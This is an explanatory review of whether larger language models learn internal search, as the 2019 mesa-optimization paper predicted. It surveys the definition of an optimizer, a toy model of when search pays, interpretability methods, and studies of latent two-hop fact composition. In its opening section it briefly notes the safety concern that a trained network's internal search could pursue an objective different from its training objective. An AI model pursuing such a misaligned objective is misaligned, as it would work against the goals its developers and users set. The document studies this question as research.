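# Model size and internal search in language models: the 2019 prediction and the evidence

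## The 2019 prediction and what would count as search

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce a sentence, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The network does arithmetic in a series of layers, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Many current models have billions of them. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. A forward pass is one run of the text through all the layers, ending in the probabilities for the next token.

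A training process, usually gradient descent, sets the model's parameters. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text. No one designed the resulting program, and it is not obvious what kind of program it is. It may be a huge collection of heuristics, learned rules that map features of the input to an output without comparing alternatives. Or parts of it may do something closer to deliberation, generating several possible answers, rating them and keeping the best.

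In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that whether a model learns to search internally should depend in part on its size. They reasoned that a larger model can represent more algorithms, so training is more likely to find one that searches. Researchers can now begin to check this prediction because language models have grown enormously since 2019 and there are tools for examining their activations.

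"Scale" here can mean the number of parameters, the number of layers, the amount of training data, or the training compute, which is the total arithmetic used in training. The number of layers fixes how many steps a forward pass can take in sequence. The four usually rise together, because a developer who builds a bigger network tends to train it on more text and use more compute to do so. But widening each layer adds parameters without adding layers, and a longer training run increases compute without changing either.

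### The definition of an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent fits the definition, since it searches through parameter settings and scores them by the model's error. So does a program that looks through possible plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues say image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, because training has optimized them for accuracy but they run no optimization of their own.

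If gradient descent produces a network that itself runs a search, there are two optimizers. The training process is the base optimizer, and the trained network is the mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole network, described in terms of the algorithm it runs, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* warns against picturing a small agent inside it. The paper treats mesa-optimizers as a safety concern because the objective that the network's search uses may differ from the one used in training. Similarly, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans plan for other things, and some choose not to have children.

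The definition is about internal structure, so behavior alone cannot show that a system meets it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger pointed out that a network that searches and a network made of heuristics can give the same results throughout training. He gave the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. He guessed that it had no very coherent objective inside and consisted mostly of heuristics that training had kept because they won games, even though it looked as if it was trying to win. In the extreme case, a lookup table containing the right output for every input would match any optimizer's behavior exactly without doing any search.

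Hubinger gave two reasons for defining an optimizer by its internal computation rather than its behavior. First, asking how likely gradient descent is to find an optimizer requires some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside, how simple it is and how much computation it needs. Second, the two kinds of network may behave differently on inputs unlike those in training, because a search can work out a new answer while a heuristic applies the rule it already has. The internal definition leaves the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have found search. The 2019 paper concedes that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that researchers' limited ability to interpret networks made individual cases hard to judge.

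### Capacity and its proviso

Hubinger and colleagues make the claim about size in a discussion of what they call reachability. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it reaches an algorithm only if a path of more or less steady improvement leads there. Search algorithms can be hard to reach this way, since much of their machinery may have to be in place before any of it improves performance. Hubinger and colleagues argue that greater "model capacity" broadens the space of algorithms that training can find, which makes it more likely to find a mesa-optimizer, "assuming the base optimizer is incentivized to do so".

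Capacity in this sentence means the range of algorithms a model can learn, not its number of parameters. The authors' examples of high capacity are recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, and neural Turing machines, which can read from and write to a memory. In their view, a tabular model, which learns a separate output for each input, will never be a mesa-optimizer, however many entries its table has.

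In their version of the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues used the term "algorithmic range" where the paper has "model capacity". A reader asked how this differed from a model's expressivity. Another comment gave the example of a tabular learner, which has high capacity because it can fit nearly anything, but low algorithmic range because all it does is look up entries. One of the authors replied that the two terms meant basically the same thing, with "range" leaning a little more toward general procedures, and said he had changed the paper's wording to avoid confusing machine learning researchers.

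That change was unfortunate, because the comment had identified a real distinction. Extra parameters let a language model store more, but whether they let it carry out new kinds of procedure depends on where they are added. More layers allow more steps in sequence, while wider layers allow more computation in parallel at each step. Hubinger took much the same view on AXRP. He thought depth matters because a network can produce possibilities in its early layers and refine them in later ones, and that selecting for shallow networks would work against search. He also said size alone could help if one accepts the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, the idea that training a large network mostly strengthens smaller sub-networks that happened to start out near a good solution. The number of sub-networks rises very quickly as the network grows, so a big enough network might contain something close to a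 search procedure before training begins.

The prediction applies to models with a wider range of reachable algorithms, and only where search would improve their performance in training. This makes it narrower than the claim that bigger models search more.

### A toy model of when search pays

Perfect play at tic-tac-toe takes only a few simple rules, so a network doesn't need search to learn it. Chess and Go have many more possible positions, and Hubinger and colleagues thought a network would plausibly have to learn something like search to play them well. They explain the difference by asking where the work of finding a good output takes place.

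"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures optimization power in bits. Each bit halves the space of possibilities, so ten bits narrow it down to one option in 1,024. The base optimizer can contribute bits during training by tuning the model's rules, and the model can contribute more by searching when it runs. A search at run time only has to suit the situation at hand, while tuning has to suit every situation the model might meet.

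Suppose there are N different situations and each needs a completely different policy. Let P be the optimization power that training supplies, which the authors take to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let x be the power that the model applies by itself in each situation, and let f(x) be what training must spend to build a model capable of that much search. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning and spreads over all N situations. The total power that reaches each situation is

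(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model supposes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest, under the constraint that P − f(x) cannot fall below zero.

The paper does not specify f. As an example, let f(x) = x², so that a stronger search takes disproportionately more bits to build, and let P be 10,000 bits. The total is largest where its derivative, 1 − 2x/N, equals zero, which gives x = N/2. With 10 situations, the best x is 5. Building that much search uses 25 of the 10,000 bits and barely changes the total. With 1,000 situations, the formula gives x = 500, which would take 250,000 bits. Only 10,000 are available, so x can be at most 100, which uses all the bits on search and leaves none for tuning.

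| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation from tuning | Bits per situation from search | Total | Total if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The budget starts to bind at N = 200. Beyond that point search does all the work.

The formula has no term for network size, but scale can enter it in three places, with different effects. One is P, which rises with longer training. With 1,000 situations, raising P to 1,000,000 increases the best x from 100 to 500 and the bits supplied by tuning from 0 to 750. The extra training produces more search, but search makes up a smaller share of the total. With 10 situations, x stays at 5 however large P becomes, and all the extra training goes into heuristics.

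A bigger or better-suited network might instead lower f, which is how much of the budget it takes to find a search procedure. This is the closest the formula comes to the claim about capacity. If f(x) were x²/4, the model with 1,000 situations and the original budget could reach x = 200 instead of 100.

The third place is a ceiling on x. The paper notes in a footnote that a learned algorithm has limited computational power. When a language model produces one token, its fixed number of layers imposes such a ceiling. If the ceiling were 20 bits, the model with 1,000 situations would get 20 bits from search and 9.6 from tuning, and any increase in the training budget would go entirely to tuning.

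The authors call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Readers of the forum version disputed one of them, that the effort needed to build a search procedure does not depend on the environment. One commenter called this "blatantly false" for anything short of an idealized, fully general optimizer. Practical search procedures carry knowledge of their domain, and some problems that are intractable in general become easy once they have a particular structure. The author who replied under Hubinger and colleagues' post partly conceded the point, saying the effort need only be relatively independent of the environment. He suspected that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they require. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the exchange ended there. If f does rise along with N, a more varied environment makes search more valuable but also harder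 to build, so variety favors search less strongly.

The assumption that every situation needs its own policy matters just as much for language models. Ordinary text is extremely varied, yet a single rule of grammar applies in millions of sentences. If one heuristic covers many situations, there are far fewer truly separate situations than different texts. The authors admit that N is vague in this way, since one can divide an environment at several levels.

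### Whether larger models compress more or less

Compression can create an incentive to search, as can variety in the task. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that must output a path through a single long maze. The network could store every turn, but a general procedure for solving mazes would take a shorter description. A training process with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might therefore produce a maze solver, even if the network was trained on only one maze.

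A preference for simplicity can come from explicit penalties on the parameters or from the architecture, since neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. A preference for fast programs works against search, because it pushes the base optimizer to compute useful rules in advance so that the model does less work at run time. The authors conjecture that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Letting the model save intermediate results and return to them favors search, because it gives the model more time.

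The effect of model size is harder to determine. A small network can represent only functions of limited complexity, so training has to "squeeze out" as much performance as the space permits, which favors compressed policies, including search. A larger network can learn a wider range of algorithms, but it has less need for compression because it has room to store the turns of many mazes. The paper never weighs these two effects against each other. A later section considers only the wider range of algorithms, and calls a large capacity "both a blessing and a curse" because the model can represent its training objective more faithfully but is also more likely to be a mesa-optimizer.

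At the end of that year Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), took up the difficulty in *Inductive biases stick around*, arguing that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. He relied on double descent, in which a network's error on new data first falls as the network grows, then rises around the point where it can only just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Past that point every model has zero training error, so the larger ones must do better on new data because they better match the built-in biases of training. If those biases roughly favor simplicity, the larger model is the simpler one.

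The replies pointed out several gaps. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, drew the opposite conclusion, that larger models are more complex and so something odd must be happening in double descent. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit all their data, so the argument, which evhub limits to models with zero training error, would not apply to them. Shah thought the case for mesa-optimization didn't need double descent anyway, since human brains also have too few parameters to fit all their data and still plan. A second commenter noted that double descent disappears if training stops when performance on held-out data stops improving, which he said is what people do in all realistic settings. A third, John Maxwell, objected to the word "simple", because gradient descent may favor smooth functions, while the argument for search needs it to favor functions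 with short descriptions, and the two properties don't always go together.

Another objection is that search is compact, but that this doesn't settle whether networks will learn it. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a later forum post, argues that the simplicity argument is much weaker for programs that must run on a fixed amount of compute, as deep networks do, and that search uses both compute and memory inefficiently. A search procedure is short because it is a loop, which a program can state once and run a thousand times, but a network that passes its input through its layers only once needs separate layers for each round of the loop.

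The most direct challenge to the prediction about size came in the comments on the 2019 post. The commenter who had attacked the toy model held that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. He suspected that if an existing model did perform something like a tree search, a larger version trained the same way would not. Another reader answered with a game designed to defeat heuristics. Players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and after each move a cryptographic hash function scrambles the whole string. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the result is 1. No feature of a position indicates who is winning, so it seems a player can only try out the continuations. The first commenter agreed and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, a category he did not yet know how to define.

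Text prediction does not clearly fall on either side of that line. The paper deals mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' post complained that it hardly considered models that learn to match given answers, as language models do. One relevant passage suggests that a model of human judgment may help to predict data that humans produced. Since humans often plan toward goals, a network that can represent planning might also use the same machinery for its own planning. However, developers used vastly more compute to train many models of 2019 than to run them, so Hubinger and colleagues thought it was generally better for the base optimizer to do most of the optimization, with "a network of highly-tuned heuristics" as the result. Two years later, on AXRP, Hubinger still guessed that most systems of the time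 had no internal search, but he added that he had no real way of knowing.

### Reading an activation and changing it

Any answer has to come from the model's activations, which researchers study in two basic ways. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as the word that will end a line of verse. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations contain that information. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match. If it does, that activation helped cause the output, which a probe alone can't show.

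A probe shows less because information can be present without having any effect. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could presumably read several future numbers from the model's activations, even though the task doesn't require a plan.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probing and patching can give different results on real models. They had language models complete rhyming couplets and examined the activations at the line break, before the second line begins. In three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, probes could detect the coming rhyme there, and the signal grew stronger with model size. They then replaced the line-break activation with one from a run whose first line had a different rhyme. Only in Gemma-3-27B did the second line frequently switch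 to the new rhyme. In all the others the patch had almost no effect, and the models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The probe results alone would have suggested that larger models in general come to plan their rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui suggest that in the models that did not respond, the line-break position may simply pick up information from the nearby rhyme word that no later step uses.

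Patching shows that the model uses an activation, but not how the model arrived at it. A word the model chose over nine alternatives can have exactly the same effect on what follows as a word it recalled directly from memory.

### From a stored answer to a search

What researchers find inside a language model can be any of five things, and only the last would meet the 2019 definition.

1. A stored answer. Given "The capital of Texas is", the model outputs "Austin" because training has tied the two together.

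2. A composition of facts. Asked for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model can first retrieve France and then the euro. France, which the question never names, is the bridge entity. A correct answer is weak evidence that the model took this route, since it may have learned to link the tower to the euro directly. Better evidence would be an intervention that replaces the representation of France with that of Japan and turns the answer into the yen.

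3. A representation of a later word. While the model processes "Texas", it may already have a representation of "Austin" that causes it to output that word two tokens later. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning, and they require the causal link, so a successful probe is not enough. In their example the word "is" in between owes nothing to Austin, since anyone could predict it without knowing the capital.

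4. Backward planning. Here the represented word also shapes the words before it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an", and the choice depends on a noun it has yet to write. If a representation of "accountant" makes it output "an", the model has worked back from the later word to the earlier one.

5. A search over scored candidates. To finish a line that must rhyme with "fright", a model would represent several possible endings, perhaps "night", "light" and "height", rate each for how well it suits the poem, and write toward the one with the highest rating.

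The fourth and the fifth are easy to confuse because "planning" suggests both. The accountant example doesn't require a second candidate. The model can fetch "accountant" from memory, just as it fetches "Austin", and then apply a rule about articles and vowels. *What's the plan?* (2026), which tests 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, uses a similar pair of conditions. A representation must help cause the goal word, and the words in between must make the goal word more likely. Either a network of heuristics or a mesa-optimizer could satisfy both conditions.

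To count as search, a language model must compare options against an objective that the network represents, and must do so within the computation that produces its output scores. The output scores themselves are not enough, because every language model ends its forward pass by giving a number to each token in its vocabulary, and the software often picks the token with the highest. An image classifier does the same with its labels, and Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count image classifiers as optimizers.

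A model could also do something between pure heuristic and pure search, such as recalling two candidates by rote and comparing only those. *searching for searching for search*, a forum post from early 2024, treats the difference as a spectrum. It leaves open where the leading models of the time fell on that spectrum, but says they were not searching particularly well.

The candidates could be hard to recognize even in a model that does search. *Searching for Search* points out that an efficient search would run over compressed representations, because good solutions make up a larger share of that space. It adds that the more a network compresses a representation, the more it looks like noise to an outside observer. A researcher who looks for three rhyme words and finds none therefore hasn't ruled out that the model compared candidates. Evidence for search is easier to specify. If a model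 represents several candidates together with their scores, then lowering the winner's score should make the model choose the runner-up, and changing the represented objective should reorder all the candidates.

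## Two-hop questions about facts learned in pretraining

A model that searches internally must be able to use the result of one internal step as the input to another. Two-hop questions test a simple case of this. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person first recalls that the singer is Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, and then that his mother's name was Lula. A language model may have learned both facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, which uses ordinary text. If the model writes out its steps before the answer, in a chain of thought, it can write "Stevie Wonder" and then read the name back. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both lookups inside its layers, which is called latent reasoning.

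### A gap that did not shrink

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI released in several sizes. They asked each model two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, along with the two single-fact questions each one contains. Among the two-hop questions for which a model answers both single-fact questions correctly, the compositionality gap is the share it still gets wrong.

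The gap separates knowing more facts from being better at combining them. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 50 questions out of 100 and answers 30 of those 50 in their two-hop form. It misses the other 20, so its gap is 40%. A larger model that knows both facts for 80 questions and answers 48 of them also has a gap of 40%, even though it answers 18 more two-hop questions. Similarly, in the GPT-3 models, single-fact performance improved faster with size than two-hop performance did, and the gap did not shrink.

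Press and colleagues concluded that larger models store more facts but don't get better at combining them. If this were true of language models in general, it would count against the 2019 prediction, because extra size would let a model store more facts but not run more procedures.

Later model families behaved differently. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each. The models had to name the capital of the country where a park lies, give the birth year of a book's author, translate a word's antonym into Spanish, or add 100 to a number and double the result. The gap fell from 72% to 39% between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters in Meta's Llama 3 family, and from 74% to 49% between 1 billion and 32 billion in OLMo 2, another open family. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and there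 was no improvement between the 70-billion Llama model and the 405-billion version that Meta had further trained to follow instructions.

This shows that the gap can depend on size. It doesn't overturn the GPT-3 result, because half the tasks aren't about encyclopedic facts and the prompts were short question-and-answer pairs. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, discussed below, still calls the gap "robust to model scale" in 2026. That is accurate only in the sense that the largest models still have a gap, since size can reduce it.

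### Two lookups in LLaMA-2

We can't tell from the gap which of the two lookups fails, because it measures only answers. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, examined the lookups separately in LLaMA-2, Meta's open models of 2023. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, covering 52 combinations of relations, such as "mother of song's singer".

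For the first lookup, they took the activation at the last token of the description ("the singer of 'Superstition'") and converted it into word probabilities as if it had come from the model's final layer. They used the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" to measure how strongly the model recalls him at that point. They then changed the prompt so that it no longer described him, by substituting either the entity ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). The model passed if recall was stronger with the original prompt. If the description made no difference, the model would pass half the time.

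Recall alone has the weakness of any probe, so for the second lookup Yang and colleagues intervened on the activation. Call it x, and let R(x) be the recall of Stevie Wonder. Let C(x) be the similarity between the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt and its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They moved x a small distance α in the direction that increases R fastest and asked whether C increases too, that is, whether

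d/dα C(x + α∇R(x)) > 0 at α = 0.

The chance level is again one half. The test compares the model's two-hop answer with its own one-hop answer, so it works even when the model has the mother's name wrong.

The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at each model's best layer.

| LLaMA-2 model | Layers | First lookup, entity substituted | First lookup, relation substituted | Second lookup |
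|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 70 billion | 80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Larger models performed the first lookup more often, but not the second. Of the 52 relation combinations, the number that passed the first test more than 80% of the time rose from 18 to 34 in the version that changed the entity, and from 21 to 38 in the version that changed the relation. On the second test, the number above 80% fell from 10 to 5. Parameters and layers increase together in these models, so the comparison can't show which of them strengthened the first lookup.

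There is evidence of the whole route only when both tests succeed on the same prompt, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. With entity substitution, the smallest model reached a joint rate of 0.46 and the larger ones did no better. With relation substitution, the best joint rate rose from 0.38 in the smallest model to 0.43 in the largest. That rise probably comes from the first lookup alone. If the two tests were independent, multiplying their separate rates would give joint rates of about 0.40 for the smallest model and 0.46 for the largest. The observed rates are close to these, but the calculation is rough because the tests peak at different layers.

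Some combinations were stronger than the averages suggest. With entity substitution, 12 of the 52 combinations had a joint rate above 0.64 in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 7 in the 7-billion model and 3 in the 13-billion model. One combination exceeded 0.64 in every model and under both substitutions. It asks for the national anthem of a country that the prompt identifies by its leader, so its bridge entity is a country.

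Yang and colleagues suggested that the lack of improvement in the second lookup might explain why the gap in GPT-3 had not shrunk, and that the existing approach to scaling might have limits here. The evidence is too indirect for a firm conclusion. Their tests record the direction of an effect but not its size, so a very slight shift toward the right answer counts as much as a decisive one. The tests also cover only one route through one layer at a time. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may combine the facts in other ways, which would make their rates a lower bound.

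### Shortcuts and the type of bridge

A model can also get a two-hop question right without using the bridge entity. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But many texts mention Johansson and the United States together, and the United States is a good guess for any question about host countries. A larger model has learned more such associations, so its two-hop accuracy could rise even if it is no better at combining facts.

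Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, filtered their questions using only the model itself. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also gave the model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if it answered "Yoko Ono" to either. This removed roughly 8,000 to 12,000 of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The filter catches associations that still produce the answer when part of the question is missing, but it could miss weaker ones.

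In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) tested 41 models with stricter controls against shortcuts. They excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also chose relations and facts to remove cases where a model could guess the answer or get it from a partial match. Their score, latent composability, is the share of questions a model gets right when it knows both facts, which is essentially the reverse of the compositionality gap.

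The result depended heavily on the type of bridge. The best models reached 80% when the bridge was a country but 5% when it was a year (about 6% in the preprint). Larger models within a family did only slightly better than smaller ones. Models did much better when they could write out their steps, so the facts were available to them.

The two figures correspond to compositionality gaps of 20% and 95%. This 75-point difference is more than twice the improvement that Khandelwal and Pavlick found between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models. An average over mixed questions therefore depends as much on the mix of questions as on the model, and two studies with different mixes can easily reach different conclusions about the effect of scale.

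Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found that models represent the bridge more often on the kinds of question they compose well. That supports the view that models use the bridge to reach the answer, but it doesn't explain why years are so hard. The reason may be which facts the training text combines. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with synthetic biographies, a model got 97% of single-fact questions right and almost none of the two-hop ones. Adding text that combined facts helped with new questions about the people in that text, but never with questions about anyone else. Ordinary writing often connects a place to its country and then to a fact about that country, but it rarely connects an actress's birth year to an Olympic host. If that is the explanation, more varied data would help more than a larger network.

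Even without an obvious shortcut, a model may skip the middle step. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge, or intermediate answer, in the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using only cases in which it answered correctly. When the task was to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. In most examples, the bridge was either clearly detectable or almost undetectable. The direct route was more common on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's representation gives a result close to the answer's representation, which is much more like a heuristic than like two lookups.

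Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the bridge appeared (r² = 0.22). The method may miss some forms of the bridge, though interventions on the activations also supported a difference between the two routes. So a model can become more accurate on two-hop questions without doing more composition, and we can't tell from the falling gap in the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families alone which route improved.

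### Hopping too late

Biran and colleagues proposed an explanation for failures in which the model knows both facts. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, each layer has its own parameters, so a fact that the model can retrieve in early layers may be unavailable in later ones. Suppose a model can look up John Lennon's wife only in layers 5 to 10. If it doesn't identify the performer of "Imagine" as Lennon until layer 12, it is too late to look up his wife.

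To find out where each lookup happens, the researchers copied an activation into a second prompt that asks the model to describe what the activation represents. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the bridge as present. They tested six models from LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and the open Pythia family. At the last token of "Imagine", they found the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. The answer then tended to appear in later layers, at the last token of the whole prompt. They could usually detect information passing between the two tokens in the middle layers, either by blocking the later token from reading the earlier one or by looking for the bridge at the later token.

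The timing fits the account better in some models than in others. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. In LLaMA 2 13B and the smaller Pythia model, however, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so lateness can't fully explain why those two models fail.

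Their stronger test was an intervention they call back-patching. They took questions where the model had learned both facts but gave the wrong combined answer, and copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token. They then continued the forward pass, so the copied activation went through the layers in between a second time. In 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer.

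"Some choice" matters here because the experimenters knew the answer and counted a success if any pair of layers produced it. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the second layer is earlier than the first, and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some repairs could be luck. For the same reason, we can conclude little from the finding that back-patching left at least one working choice for every question the model already answered correctly. The authors say it isn't a practical way to run a model, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

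The repair rates also don't show that larger models avoid the problem. The rate was 57% to 58% for LLaMA 3 70B and 39% to 47% for LLaMA 3 8B, but the larger model also has many more pairs to try. In the 70B model, the bridge first appeared around layer 27 of 80 in successful cases and layer 29 in failures. That left about 50 layers for the second lookup, yet the model still failed on many questions. Extra depth seems to help only if the later layers also contain the necessary facts.

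Composition then takes extra parameters, since a model may have to store the same fact at two depths to use it as either the first or the second hop. The same difficulty came up in the objection that a network without loops needs separate layers for each round of a search. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a related fault in an eight-layer transformer whose upper layers had mostly learned to output finished answers. Running the input through shared layers twice greatly improved its two-hop performance.

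### Models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-3, LLaMA-2 and Pythia are now old. The best recent measurement on known facts comes from *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues), a preprint of October 2026. It tested models with written reasoning turned off, on questions built from chains of Wikidata facts, and used only chains for which the model answered every single-fact question correctly. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families combined two remembered facts 37% to 64% of the time, leaving gaps of 36% to 63%. When the prompt supplied the same kind of facts under invented names, the models combined every pair.

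The filter in this study was fairly light. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbors in the chain, but two entities can appear together in thousands of documents without such a link. Any remaining shortcuts would inflate the scores, so the true gaps may be larger. With four facts, accuracy fell to 12% or less. A model that joined each pair of facts 64% of the time, regardless of position, would complete all three joins about 26% of the time. The lower observed accuracy suggests that later lookups are harder than earlier ones, as expected if the model runs out of usable layers, although longer chains also involve different facts.

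Greenblatt's forum post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports better results. He asked models questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" and required them to answer immediately. He avoided pairs of facts that are likely to occur together, and tried to ensure that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. On two-hop questions, GPT-4 (2023) scored 9.7%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (2025) scored 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. On three-hop questions, the same models scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

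Most of these bridges are numbers, many of them years, which makes the 60% more impressive. The best models in the 41-model study composed only 5% of questions with a year as the bridge. The two sets of questions are different, but much of that weakness may be gone.

The results are hard to attribute to model size for two reasons. First, the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Without this filler, Opus 4 fell from 31% to 17% and Gemini 3 Pro from 60% to 46%. The filler has no useful content, but the model does computation at every extra token, so it can do more work in parallel with the same parameters and number of layers. Second, the developers don't publish the sizes of these models, and newer models weren't always better (Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5).

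There is also a risk that hidden reasoning inflated the Gemini score. Users can't turn off that model's reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the beginning of its reply and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. He put the chance of substantial inflation at a bit less than 10%. The GPT-4 score, by contrast, may understate that model's ability to combine facts. He reports checking the single facts on Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7% of them, and an older model that knew fewer would get a lower two-hop score even if it were just as good at combining them.

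In January 2023, Leo Gao, an AI researcher, predicted that future models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of similar sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89%. When the questions instead asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two facts, their scores dropped to 7.3% and 36%. A model can retrieve the two numbers in parallel because the question names both subjects, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. Lookups that depend on an intermediate result seem to be much harder for these models than retrieving several facts at once.

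Subramani's forum post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* (2026) reports another large improvement, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor GPT-6 Astra. The post's table shows selected problems, all of which Sol does badly on, so it exaggerates the difference between the two models and doesn't give an overall success rate for either.

It is fairly clear from recent evidence that the best models have improved, but not why. The three models in the October preprint come from different developers, and the commercial models differ in training data, methods and, presumably, size. No adequate study has yet compared models of different sizes within one 2025 or 2026 family on facts learned in pretraining while controlling for shortcuts.

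### One bridge at a time

A model is composing facts, not just recalling a stored answer, when the bridge entity appears in its activations and strengthening that entity's representation moves the answer in the right direction. This composition isn't search, because a model can go from "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder to his mother, Lula, without considering any other singer.

These questions give a model little reason to consider a second candidate for the bridge. In 2024, Yang and colleagues chose facts with a single or best-known answer. Detkov and colleagues used relations that allow only one value, and Greenblatt kept to years in which one person won the Nobel Prize in question. These choices make the answers easy to grade, but they also mean the model doesn't have to choose between several possible bridges. Hubinger and colleagues expected search only where it improves performance, and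 considering a second candidate would rarely help on these questions. The absence of search here is therefore weak evidence against their prediction.

A better test would use a description that fits several things until another condition rules most of them out. For example, to name the capital of the country that borders both Spain and Italy, a model could represent Spain's neighbors, check whether each borders Italy, and continue with France. But it might have learned the association between Spain, Italy and France directly, so a correct answer would be evidence of search only if the model could also be shown to have represented Portugal and Andorra as candidates.

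The two-hop results are relevant to how much search could fit into a forward pass, because search also takes a series of dependent steps. The model has to generate candidates, score them and then choose one. The number of hops is only a rough guide to how many of these steps a model can manage, since retrieving a fact may take more layers than comparing two scores. But if current models rarely complete four dependent lookups before answering, a long search over remembered facts is unlikely to fit. A shallow search that weighs several candidates in parallel would still be possible.

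## Facts taught separately that models fail to combine

Researchers can't fully rule out that two real facts appeared together in a model's training data, so some use invented facts instead. For example, a model might be trained on one document that says Russ is married to Hay and another that says Hay was born in a city called Showing, where both people and the city are fictional. If the model can then answer correctly when asked where Russ's spouse was born, it can't have memorized the two facts together, because no document contains both.

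### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, ran this experiment by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small new dataset. They invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city, and phrased every question about them in 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop question for the test.

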